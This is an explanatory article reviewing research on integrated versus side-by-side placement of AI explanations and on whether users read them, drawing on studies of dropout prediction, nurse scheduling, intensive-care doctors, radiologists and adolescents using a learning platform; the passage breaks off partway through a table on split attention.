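# Where to place AI explanations, and why users ignore them: integrated versus side-by-side presentation

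## What is the difference between integrating an explanation and showing it beside the output?

An AI explanation is information that helps a person understand or check an AI system's output, which may be a prediction, a recommendation, a score or an answer to a question. An integrated explanation sits inside or directly on the interface element it explains. A side-by-side explanation appears at the same time as the output, but in its own panel, chart or block of text.

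The choice matters because many users skim explanations or skip them. Ooge, Vanneste and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents* that pupils did not connect the explanations on a learning platform with the exercises they explained, and advised designers to integrate explanations tightly. This advice covers several separate design decisions.

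Suppose a university uses an AI system to predict which students will drop out, so that advisers can offer help early. An adviser opens a student's record and sees the prediction "will drop out" above a table of data such as exams passed, average grade and tuition payments. The system also computes feature importances, which measure how much each input contributed to the prediction. Failed exams and unpaid tuition counted towards this prediction, while a decent average grade counted against it. The designer could colour the table rows red and green, draw a bar chart in a panel beside the table, write a paragraph below it, or put the explanation behind a button labelled "why?". Spillner, Ringe and colleagues built three of these formats (colours, chart and text) for an experiment on dropout prediction in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025).

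### Four properties of placement

| Version | Distance from the data | Anchored to the exact row? | Visible by default? | Responds to the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rows | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bar chart in a side panel | One panel away | Only if the designer adds a link | Yes | Only if the designer adds a control |
| Paragraph below the table | Grows with the length of the table | Only by naming the row | Yes | No |
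| "Why?" button | Depends on where the explanation opens | Depends on what opens | No | It opens, but the content stays fixed |

Distance is how far the eye has to travel between the explanation and the thing explained. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for a system that detects fake product reviews. One colours suspicious words in the review. The other lists reasons in a separate panel, which requires "spatial remapping" because the reader has to match each reason to the passage it concerns. Even so, 166 people preferred the panel on all six of the study's rating scales, including understandability, trust and mental effort. This is weak evidence about the effect of distance, because the coloured words came without any reasons. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they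 are relevant".

Anchoring is separate from placement. An anchor is a visible or clickable link between a piece of an explanation and the exact item it is about. A coloured row has one automatically, and a chart beside the table can have one too, if the tuition row lights up when the adviser points at the tuition bar. *InterLink* (2025), an interface for reading documents that mix text, program code and results, keeps the text in a left-hand column, and hovering over an element highlights what belongs to it. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, describe a hospital prototype that also combines separate placement with anchoring. Its list of suggested shift changes stands apart from the shift plan, and the plan highlights each shift that a suggestion would alter.

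An explanation can be close to the output without being anchored to a specific part of it. A paragraph directly under the table that mentions "academic performance" leaves the adviser to work out which rows it refers to. *Kori* (2021), a tool for connecting text with charts, treats highlighting and closeness as alternative solutions to the same reading problem. Some evidence suggests that anchors change where people look. In the eye-tracking study *Linking Use Cases and Associated Requirements* (2021), readers of software specifications moved their gaze from a description to the related requirements 6.4 times on average when the description contained integrated links, and 1.4 times when it had no links. Less detailed links produced no statistically significant increase.

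Explanations also differ in whether the user sees them without asking. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, reviewed 217 studies and distinguish explanations that appear on request, always, or depending on the context. Their taxonomy divides presentation into format, perspective and the alternatives used for comparison, but does not include position on the screen. An on-demand explanation stays hidden until the user opens it, but it can still be fully integrated. For example, an icon in the tuition row might unfold a note inside that row. The note would be close and anchored, but an adviser who never clicked the icon would never see it. A side panel, however, can stay open all day. Designers can also change this property alone. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) describes a tutoring system that originally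 showed explanations only when users clicked a "why this hint" button, and a version that opened the first page automatically.

The last property is whether the explanation responds to what the user does. *X-SYS* (2026) defines an explanation as interactive when user actions can change which model or explanation is shown, compared or tested. A "why?" button that reveals one fixed text barely meets this definition. A clearer example is the slider in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), which let users change a defendant's age and see how the prediction changed. Our adviser could do the same with the student's tuition debt. Such designs are less common in research than one might expect, and a substantial share of user studies still rely on screenshots, prepared texts or mock-ups, according to the survey *Human-Centered Explainability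 in Interactive Information Systems* (2025).

These properties tend to change together. When Ooge and colleagues redesigned their interface, they linked the explanation to a slider that updated it live, but also dropped one of the two explanations and redrew the other. A better reception after such a redesign cannot be credited to placement alone.

### Kinds of explanation

Placement is also separate from content. A why explanation describes what led the system to its output, for example that the student has failed exams and owes tuition. A what-if explanation describes how the output or its consequences would change if something else were done, such as the student paying the debt. Ooge and colleagues gave pupils both kinds. One chart related the recommended exercises to the pupil's current level, and another showed how that level would rise if the pupil solved a series of exercises correctly.

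"Why" explanations often include feature importance, a set of numbers that a designer can turn into colours, bars or sentences. Highlighting, one of these visual forms, marks the influential words, rows or image regions in place, so it is integrated almost by definition. It shows which items mattered, but the user has to guess why.

Citations point users to evidence for checking an answer, but they need not reveal anything about how the system reached it. A citation may link to another website or open the evidence in the same window. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking screen that shows the system's verdict, its certainty and an explanation, with the evidence in boxes that participants click to open. Keeping the evidence on the same screen also let the researchers measure who chose to look at it.

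### Information density and cognitive load

Information density is the number of separate pieces of information that a screen or explanation presents at once. It can vary a lot between versions that supposedly carry the same content. The sample text in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues uses three paragraphs to cover about a dozen facts about one student, from exam results to the mother's occupation, and to offer possible reasons why many of them matter. By contrast, coloured rows add no sentences to the table.

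Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory, which holds the limited amount people can think about at once. *LINK* (2026), a library of design patterns for educational software, distinguishes the load of the material itself from the extra load its presentation adds. Load depends on the task, the layout and the person as well as on how dense the screen is. Twelve bars and twelve coloured rows show the same number of importances, but someone reading the bars may have to search the table for each matching row. Learning researchers call the resulting loss the split-attention effect. According to *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026), it arises when viewers must mentally combine related information from separate places.

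Researchers often measure load with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate things such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Changing the format of an explanation does not always change these ratings. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found no significant difference in overall load between three explanation formats among 213 participants. Users complain more consistently about very dense text. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found through interviews and observations that long blocks of text overwhelmed users who were short of time.

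### Four stages at which an explanation can fail

An adviser may not notice the bar chart, may notice it but not read it, may read it but misunderstand it, or may understand it and make the same decision she would have made without it. Each of these four failures needs a different fix and a different measure. The nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues contains an actual or possible example of each, but it had only 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts.

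Under each suggested shift change, a line of grey text gave the reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Three participants missed these lines entirely. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the median share of viewing time spent on the advice area rose from 18.8% to 23.7% when explanations were on the screen. But that area held both the advice and its explanations, so we can't tell from this figure who looked at the grey text.

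Others in the same study noticed the explanations but found them too text-heavy to engage with fully. Researchers usually look for this by measuring time. Spillner and colleagues logged how long people took to make a final decision after the AI's suggestion appeared. A short time is more informative because it can rule out a full reading, whereas a long one may mean careful reading, confusion or simply more words. For on-demand explanations, clicks show whether people opened them, but not whether they read on.

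**Users may read an explanation without understanding it.** Comprehension questions test for this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed people feature-importance charts for two sample credit applicants, then quizzed them on two new ones. The nurse-scheduling prototype drew a shaded band around its forecasts that widened as the forecast became less certain. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants averaged 0.31 when asked to name the days with the most uncertain forecast of staff absences, and 0.94 when asked to name the days that needed action. Many had looked for the band's highest point instead of its widest part, and a note on how to read the band did not fix this.

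**People may understand an explanation without using it in their decisions.** Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations served as reassurance, because people also spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when they had them. That is plausible, but the average could also stay flat if explanations made people accept some suggestions more often and others less often. A study with 16 participants could also miss a modest effect.

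Counting accepted suggestions can also mislead because people may have agreed with the AI from the start. Many experiments therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates towards the AI's.

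Neither number measures whether switching was wise. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the adviser and the system disagree about ten students. The system is right about six of them and the adviser about four. The table compares her decisions with and without an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
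|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI when it is right | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Switches to the AI when it is wrong (overreliance) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Keeps her own answer when the AI is right (underreliance) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Switch fraction | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The explanation has passed every stage up to use, since it nearly doubles the switch fraction, and it has also reduced underreliance. But the adviser now accepts all four of the system's errors and is right about no more students than before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that use objective measures of appropriate reliance and excludes studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

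## Do people read the explanations they are shown?

People often do not read explanations in full, and they seem to read least when the AI agrees with what they already think. The most direct evidence comes from the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues. They had planned to compare how workflow and format affect trust in an AI system, and assumed that participants would read the explanations. When the researchers found from the logs that many participants had barely looked at the explanations, they analysed that behaviour instead. Because they chose these analyses after seeing the data, the results are weaker evidence than a planned test would give.

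The analysis covers 283 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person judged 15 students from a Portuguese university dataset. For each student, they read a table of grades, family background and tuition payments, predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's prediction, and gave a final answer. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

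### The hidden instruction

In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the student's data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention question, 87% did not follow the instruction.

This number shows that most people don't read every explanation to the end, but it doesn't measure how many skip explanations that might change their minds. The check appeared only in the second of the study's two rounds, so it doesn't cover the coloured table rows, which the researchers tested in the first. It also concerned the easiest of the 15 students. Every participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with all of them, which left them little reason to read on. Some may have read the instruction and refused to follow it, since that meant giving an answer they knew to be wrong. Spillner and colleagues themselves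 concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

Decision times are more informative. In 44.8% of cases, people gave their final answer less than five seconds after the AI's prediction appeared. The median was 5.9 seconds, and the mean was 13.2 because a few people took several minutes. The median includes the group that saw no explanation. If the 44.8% figure does too, it overstates how often people skimmed the explanations.

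People took about half as long (54%) over their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. Part of the extra time in disagreements must have gone into deciding whether to switch, so reading time may have differed by less.

### How the formats compared

| Format | Round | People analysed | Time on the final answer, relative to no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, relative to no explanation (95% interval) |
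|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | First | 72 | 1 | 1 |
| Coloured table rows | First | 74 | 1.9 | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | Second | 63 | 3.2 | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | Second | 74 | 4.0 | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |

The time multipliers come from a statistical model with a baseline of about four seconds, for cases where the AI disagreed and the screen showed no explanation. Applying them gives a typical time of about 16 seconds for the text when the AI disagreed and 9 seconds when it agreed. The sample text in the paper is about 270 words long, which takes most adults more than a minute to read. So in most cases, people probably did not read the full explanation, even in the format they spent the longest on.

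The last column covers only the cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. People switched in 42.9% of these overall. The figure of 6.5 for people with the text is an odds ratio, although Spillner and colleagues describe them as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. For people without prior AI experience, the model's baseline odds of 0.57 mean that about 36% switched without an explanation. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 raises the share to about 79%, so people in this group were a little over twice as likely to switch when they had the text. Among people who had used AI before, the odds ratio for text falls to about 1.8. The intervals are very wide, and the one for coloured rows includes the possibility of no effect.

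A bigger problem is that the two rounds used different AI systems. In the first, the researchers chose the AI's predictions in advance and then produced feature importances to match. In the second, they trained a real model, weakened it to the same accuracy, and calculated the importances with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The group without explanations was in the first round, so only two comparisons in the table are within a single round: coloured rows against no explanation, and bar chart against text. The large effects of text and charts on switching come from comparing people across rounds, so they could partly reflect the change of AI or differences between the two sets of recruits.

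The text also included reasons that the chart did not, because ChatGPT added them when it wrote the text from the feature importances. The sample text described an unemployment rate of 8.9 as a sign of a stable economy, which might have helped the student find part-time work. A participant who switched after reading this may have been responding to the extra reasons rather than to the text format.

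Coloured rows, the only integrated format in the experiment, added the least time to decisions and had no clear effect on switching. Participants already knew the table, and a colour takes only a moment to see, so decision times can't show whether people skipped the colours or absorbed them quickly.

### More time did not mean more correct answers

People gave the correct final answer in 75.1% of cases when they took less than two seconds to answer, and in 66.8% when they took more than 20. People slowed down when the AI disagreed with them, and in those cases either they or the AI had to be wrong, so the lower accuracy does not show that reading did harm.

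Participants' overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's prediction to 72.3% after. The AI's own accuracy was 73%, so they did about as well as they would have by accepting every prediction without reading anything. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often when it was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%). But people without AI experience who read the text switched at nearly the same rate whether the AI was right (77%) or wrong (73%). The text persuaded them without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones, although these last figures come from small subgroups and the comparison is purely descriptive.

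### What eye tracking adds

Eye tracking can show where people looked, which a log of decision times cannot. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation room. The doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed doses recommended by a fictitious AI, along with four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescriptions. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

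One of the four explanations described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in mortality. The third listed the five most important inputs, and the fourth listed the three training cases that had influenced the AI most.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe. The screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes hold still on one spot) with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. An explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to show whether this difference is real.

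This result is discouraging because one argument for showing explanations is that they help experts catch dangerous advice. However, the explanations in this experiment were unlikely to help. Nagendran and colleagues used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so a doctor who studied them closely would have found no new clue to the error. They also showed all four at once, and doctors might have treated a single explanation differently.

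The doctors did look at the explanations, and each one drew 3.3 to 6.1 times as much gaze as its size alone would predict. Relative to their size, the training cases drew the most gaze, yet the doctors rated their usefulness at an average of only 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. The training cases contained a lot of text, which takes longer to read. Usefulness ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four explanations, so a satisfaction questionnaire could mislead a designer about what people read.

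In the nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues, participants looked at the advice area more when it included explanations, but the number of suggestions they accepted barely changed. Each participant used both versions, in varying order. Their confidence was nearly the same, at 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without. But in interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said they felt more willing to act on the advice.

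The median share of time on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. That doesn't prove that people checked the plan less, because any time spent on new text lowers the share for everything else. The average time on the plan also fell, from 124 to 104 seconds, but times varied so much between people that the drop may be due to chance.

The content of these explanations may matter more than the gaze data. A ward manager can read "Reduction of overstaffing" in a second, but it doesn't help them judge whether this particular nurse should have the day off. The study also had no correct answer for each suggestion, so we can't tell from an unchanged acceptance rate whether the explanations failed.

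Participants in both eye-tracking studies wore eye-tracking glasses and knew that researchers were watching. Those in the nurse-scheduling study also had to think aloud. Participants may well have looked at the explanations more than they would on a normal working day.

### Professionals who disengage from AI tools

Professionals can stop paying attention to an AI tool altogether. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months, starting in 2019, studying 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital, and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion and then opened the AI's result, which disagreed with them most of the time. The lung specialists regularly took that result into account in their final diagnosis, but the radiologists who diagnosed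 breast cancer or assessed children's bone age mostly did not.

The study shows when experts will make an effort to examine an AI output, but not whether they read explanations, because none of the three tools explained its results. It also shows the limits of placement, since the lung and breast tools both drew their marks on the scan at the exact spot in question, yet the two departments treated these marks very differently.

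When the lung tool marked something unexpected, the specialists zoomed in, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One said the check was "worth the extra time". They worried about missing small nodules among hundreds of similar white spots, and the tool sometimes found one they had overlooked.

The breast specialists each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on most of them. Over the years they had seen the tool mark a lot of harmless tissue, and they usually glanced at a mark and dismissed it. The bone-age specialists' tool reported ages such as "11 years 8 months", while their reference book had only one picture per year of age. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only look at the same x-ray and book again.

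Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that experts engage with a tool when it reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence to check it against. They expect explanations to make engagement easier, but not necessarily to make people willing to engage. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the departments differed in many ways at once, and none had a tool with explanations for comparison. We also cannot say that the breast specialists were wrong to ignore their tool, because the researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes.

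Newer research shows that marks on a mammogram can hold attention under other conditions. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study, led by Jesse Gommers, in which AI support made cancer detection more accurate. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with this support spent more time looking at the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers and colleagues raised the possibility of automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it, which is the opposite of the problem the breast specialists had in the earlier study.

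Selective use also appears outside radiology. *CAIA in Practice* (2026), a field evaluation, followed counsellors who used an AI support system while advising clients by text. The counsellors opened several of its tools only briefly and hardly used them while writing replies. They used one tool, a social network graph, less and less, and often moved from it to their notes, apparently to record its errors. They criticised the AI's hypotheses about a case but kept engaging with them. Like the radiologists, the counsellors seem to have kept using what gave them something to think about. This too is evidence about AI outputs in general, since neither the graph nor the hypotheses were mainly meant to explain another output.

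### Can a quick glance be enough?

Skimming an explanation can be a sensible use of time. An explanation is worth reading if it might change a decision or help with later ones, and often it will do neither. Participants in the dropout experiment saved time mainly when the AI confirmed their answer, and the fastest final answers were no less accurate than the rest.

A glance at some explanations may also be enough if a clinician only wants to know whether the AI relied on something plausible. Cardiovascular clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked feature-importance charts because the charts gave a quick overview. One clinician noted that the most important factor matched "what I would have guessed at first glance".

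*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which clinicians used an AI system to assess infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers had expected the clinicians to want detailed explanations and were surprised when they didn't. The clinicians consulted a graph that broke the AI's prediction down into five-second windows, and weighed it against their own assessment. When the system gave one infant a risk of 76%, they concluded that the risk was low.

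Still, a plausibility check catches only errors that look odd. An AI can rely on the usual factors and be wrong about a particular patient or student, and its chart will look normal. Reading explanations only when the AI disagrees also misses errors, because the user and the AI can make the same mistake. In the dropout experiment, people abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with in fewer than 1% of cases. More careful reading might not have helped, since the explanation would mostly have listed reasons for the answer they already had.

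People may also reject good advice to save effort. In an online experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of its advice over time, although the advice was always sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the accumulated effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgement. Acceptance among these people declined less when the AI gave advice on only some of the decisions. This supports the view that evaluating advice takes real effort, but these participants avoided that effort by rejecting advice they should have taken. Because they rated their own expertise, the result may not apply to trained professionals.

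Reading explanations may also have a longer-term benefit. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that doctors can improve their practice by examining an AI's reasoning and deciding whether to change their own judgement. If so, an explanation could be worth reading even when it doesn't change the immediate decision. The argument is philosophical, and neither the dropout experiment nor the eye-tracking studies lasted long enough to test it.

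*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* gives a rough idea of how long careful reading takes. Two clinicians evaluated several formats while thinking aloud, averaging 17 seconds on the quickest, a SHAP explanation, and more than 30 on the slowest. Two people are far too few for a reliable estimate, and talking slowed them down. At 17 seconds each, a university adviser with 100 students would need about 28 minutes to study every explanation. If she read only the explanations for 20 students on whom she disagreed with the AI, she would need less than six minutes.

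That saving depends on her having her own opinion to compare with the AI's. The dropout experiment and the intensive-care study both made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they accept an output. An adviser who sees "will drop out" as soon as she opens a record may never form her own opinion, so no disagreement will prompt her to read the explanation.

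## Where does the advice to integrate explanations tightly come from?

The advice comes from sessions in which six Belgian pupils thought aloud while trying out a learning platform. Ooge and colleagues ran these sessions as the second of four small studies, which they presented at a learning analytics conference in 2025. They wanted to find out which explanations and controls suit adolescents, not to compare positions on a screen. Their advice is a sensible hypothesis, but they never tested it directly.

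The platform recommends exercises in maths or languages. It estimates a pupil's mastery level in each topic from earlier answers and compiles a series of exercises close to that level.

### The first two prototypes

The first prototype listed the recommended exercises on the left, with their difficulty and the pupil's previous attempts. A panel on the right held the explanations. A chart showed how past exercises had produced the pupil's mastery level, the why explanation compared the recommended exercises with that level, and the what-if explanation forecast the level in every topic.

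Three high school teachers and six educational technology professionals discussed this version for two hours. They all asked for clearer charts and less information. The teachers also wanted explanations that would motivate pupils, so the group considered the what-if explanation the most valuable part.

The second prototype was simpler but still showed a lot. It drew each topic as a branch, with every exercise as a dot on it, ordered from easy to hard. A label marked the pupil's mastery level, and highlighted dots near it showed the recommended exercises. The what-if explanation used the same branches to show how far the label would move.

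### What the six pupils did

The six pupils, in grades 8 to 11, each spent 15 to 30 minutes doing set tasks in a clickable mock-up of the second prototype. Ooge and colleagues observed that the pupils did not link the explanations to the recommendations, although only one of them (A1) said so. This observation led them to advise integrating explanations tightly and to warn that "simply presenting everything side-by-side might make adolescents ignore the explanations".

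Many of the pupils also did not read the legend and descriptions carefully until the researchers asked them to. One said the text "looked too serious", and another that "there was too much text". Together, the paper's quotations and summary table identify three of the six as having skipped text.

All six found the dots unclear at first. A1 thought they stood for other learners and concluded that the platform chose exercises by comparing pupils with each other, a technique called collaborative filtering. This was wrong but plausible, because a maths platform that the group had used earlier, described by Ooge, Kato and Verbert in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (2022), did choose exercises partly in this way. A1 had looked at the chart closely enough to form a theory about it but misunderstood it, so moving the chart closer to the exercises might not have prevented the mistake.

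The other five pupils understood that the recommendations depended on their previous performance and mastery level. This is compatible with the observation that nobody linked the explanations to the recommendations. A pupil can grasp the general rule, or guess it from using other learning software, without seeing that a highlighted dot stands for a particular exercise.

Two focus groups then discussed the same prototype. The smaller one, a language teacher and two former teachers who now worked in educational publishing, also found the relation between recommendations and explanations unclear. The group was small, but it had two hours to discuss the design, so pupils' inattention is unlikely to fully explain the confusion.

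### The redesign

Ooge and colleagues then dropped the why explanation and added a slider that let pupils make the next series easier or harder. As a pupil moved the slider, a redrawn what-if explanation showed how completing the series would affect their mastery, on a vertical scale of five levels from novice to expert. In another version, the slider came with encouraging sentences that changed with the chosen difficulty.

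Six new pupils, all in grade 7, tried four versions of the screen: a plain announcement of the next series, the slider alone, the slider with the what-if explanation, and the slider with the encouraging sentences. Five preferred the what-if version, mainly because it showed their progress, had little text and was colourful. One pupil had thought that completing a series correctly would always raise their mastery by a whole level, and learned from the what-if chart that it might not.

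**In the same sessions, placing text close to a useful control did not get pupils to read it.** All six pupils understood the slider immediately, but they all skipped or only glanced at the text directly above it. They read slowly and were less fluent in Dutch than the first six pupils, which may partly explain this.

### What the redesign can't show

The redesign changed much more than placement:

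| | Second prototype | Third prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Why and what-if | What-if only |
| Main visual elements | A dot for every exercise in each topic | Five mastery levels |
| Interaction | Hovering spreads out the dots, and a button reveals past performance | The chart updates as the slider moves |
| Explanation linked to | No control | The difficulty slider |
| Setting | Clickable mock-up | Working learning platform |
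| Participants | Six pupils in grades 8 to 11 | Six other pupils in grade 7 |

The five pupils who preferred the what-if version compared it only with the other three versions of the new screen. None of those showed the same chart in a separate panel, and none of these pupils saw the old prototype. Their preference shows that they liked having the chart, but not that its position mattered.

The redesign also changed what the explanation was attached to. Pupils had originally failed to connect explanations with the recommended exercises. In the third prototype, the explanation responds to a difficulty setting, and pupils can use it without looking at any exercises. The paper does not report whether these pupils connected the explanation with the exercises they then received, so the original problem may have remained, although it matters less with the new screen.

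Ooge and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their advice. They write that pupils often ignored explanations that were both disconnected and static, and suspect the lack of interactivity contributed. They call their findings preliminary, note that they judged engagement only by watching participants, and recommend eye tracking and large randomised experiments.

### Did the pupils need the explanation at all?

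Ooge and colleagues raise the possibility that the pupils may have ignored the why explanation because they had no use for it. None of the pupils asked unprompted for the reasons behind a recommendation, and only one said that knowing them would make them keener to practise. A participant in the focus groups said, "Students just want to know which exercises they should solve." The researchers suggest that pupils may lack interest in the reasons because schools usually assign them tasks and leave them few choices.

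Adults can feel the same way about software when little is at stake. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, interviewed 21 people about low-cost intelligent systems in everyday use. The effort of viewing an explanation tended to outweigh the benefit people expected from it. In a two-week diary study with 14 participants, people wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

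But some pupils do want reasons. In the 2022 experiment by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, 37 pupils received exercise recommendations with a real explanation, a meaningless one (that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation) or none. One pupil with a real explanation said, "I didn't really read the explanation", and some pupils with the meaningless one were satisfied with it. In the group without explanations, nearly everyone who gave a usable comment said they had seen no explanation or missed having one. This group also accepted fewer recommendations than either of the others. That difference doesn't show that pupils needed the information, because even the meaningless explanation was associated with higher acceptance. The result is also uncertain because each group had only 12 or 13 pupils.

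People seem more interested in explanations when they have a choice to make. Participants using *PlanGlow* (2025), a system that uses a language model to create personal study plans, viewed its weekly explanations about 13 times on average and its daily ones about 10 times. These counts don't measure how carefully people read, and people may explore a new tool more in a study than they would at home. Still, they are evidence that learners sometimes care about explanations.

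Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires*. They interviewed six American middle school students about mock-ups of a maths app. Most of the mock-ups let students choose a skill or a problem to practise. What-if explanations showed how mastery would change in the worst, usual and best case. Students used these forecasts to choose what to practise, often to avoid losing mastery. One said they were "always worried" about dropping to zero after a bad assignment.

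With the slider, the Belgian pupils also had a decision to make, and the what-if explanation gave them information relevant to it. Pupils' lack of need for the old explanations can explain why those failed and the new one succeeded, even if placement had no effect. It does not explain why adults in a focus group found the relation between explanations and recommendations unclear. Lack of need and poor placement may well both have been problems. To separate them, the researchers would have had to keep the why explanation and attach it to the individual exercises. If pupils had still ignored it, lack of need would be the more likely cause.

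### Has the group tested the advice since?

The group's other studies address related questions, but none compares an integrated explanation with a separate version of the same one. The dblp publication list *Jeroen Ooge*, which runs to August 2025, has no title that suggests such an experiment.

The closest experiment predates the advice. In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) randomly assigned 76 pupils to one of three versions of a maths platform and analysed answers from 71 of them. One version gave pupils no control over difficulty, one gave them a slider to control it, and one added a chart of the slider's effect on their mastery level. The slider alone did not significantly change trust. Adding the chart to the slider raised trust by 0.78 points on a seven-point scale and perceived transparency by 0.74.

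This gave the researchers a reason to link the slider to an explanation in the later redesign. But the experiment compared a chart with no chart, so it can't show where the chart should go. It measured what pupils thought of the platform and did not record how long they looked at the chart. Most pupils also saw their mastery rise, and the good news may have made the platform seem more benevolent.

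Another experiment shows that relevant information may not change what pupils choose. In *Nudging Adolescents Towards Recommended Maths Exercises with Gameful Rewards*, Ooge, De Braekeleer and Verbert (2024) let 154 adolescents choose from sets of exercises. Game-like rewards for choosing the recommended exercises led them to pick harder ones, but labels stating each exercise's difficulty did not. A difficulty label is only a minimal explanation, and the experiment did not test where to put it.

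One student interviewed by Borchers and colleagues did complain about information placed next to exercises. The fullest design included what-if explanations and also showed students' mastery in bars beside the exercises. The student found this "a little bit too much" and thought the bars unnecessary. Putting information close to an exercise can therefore add clutter if the user already has enough information to decide. This was one student's opinion, and all six students saw the designs in the same order.

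In the most recent related study, *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning*, Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues (2026) used data from real students to simulate learners who chose skills according to fixed rules. Simulated learners who always minimised their worst possible loss of mastery spent by far the most time practising skills they had already mastered. Several of the interviewed students wanted to avoid losses in much the same way, and what-if explanations helped them do it. An explanation that pupils read and use could therefore still lead them to practise inefficiently. Because the study used simulated learners, it can't show whether moving an explanation would get real pupils to read it.

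## Why might distance and density make people skip an explanation?

Distance makes an explanation harder to match with the thing it explains, and density makes it slower to read. Psychologists have studied the matching problem for decades by giving students diagrams with text, and have mostly found that it helps to place related information close together. But those students had to study the material, whereas users of an AI system can skip an explanation if reading it doesn't seem worth the effort.

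### How separated information strains working memory

Paul Chandler and John Sweller, two education researchers, published six experiments on this problem in 1991. In the first, industrial trainees studied electrical engineering material that they could understand only by combining the text with a diagram. Some received conventional instructions that kept the two apart, and others received instructions that integrated them. Trainees with the integrated instructions did better throughout the three-month study.

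Chandler and Sweller attributed the difference to searching. Someone reads a sentence about one part of a diagram and holds it in working memory while looking for that part. They connect the two, then find their place in the text and start again. The search uses working memory that they need for understanding the material. Printing the sentence on the relevant part of the diagram removes most of the search. In experiments published in 1992, Chandler and Sweller found that students with integrated materials spent less time on them and scored higher.

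A university adviser faces a similar search when she matches a chart of feature importances to a student's data. Suppose the table has 20 rows and the chart has eight bars, sorted by importance. For each bar, she reads the label and scans the table from the top until she finds the matching row. If the matching rows are scattered at random, she checks an average of 10.5 rows per bar, or 84 in total. Her eyes also move between the chart and the table 15 times, eight times to the table and seven times back.

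| Layout | Moves between chart and table | Rows checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chart sorted by importance | 15 | 84 |
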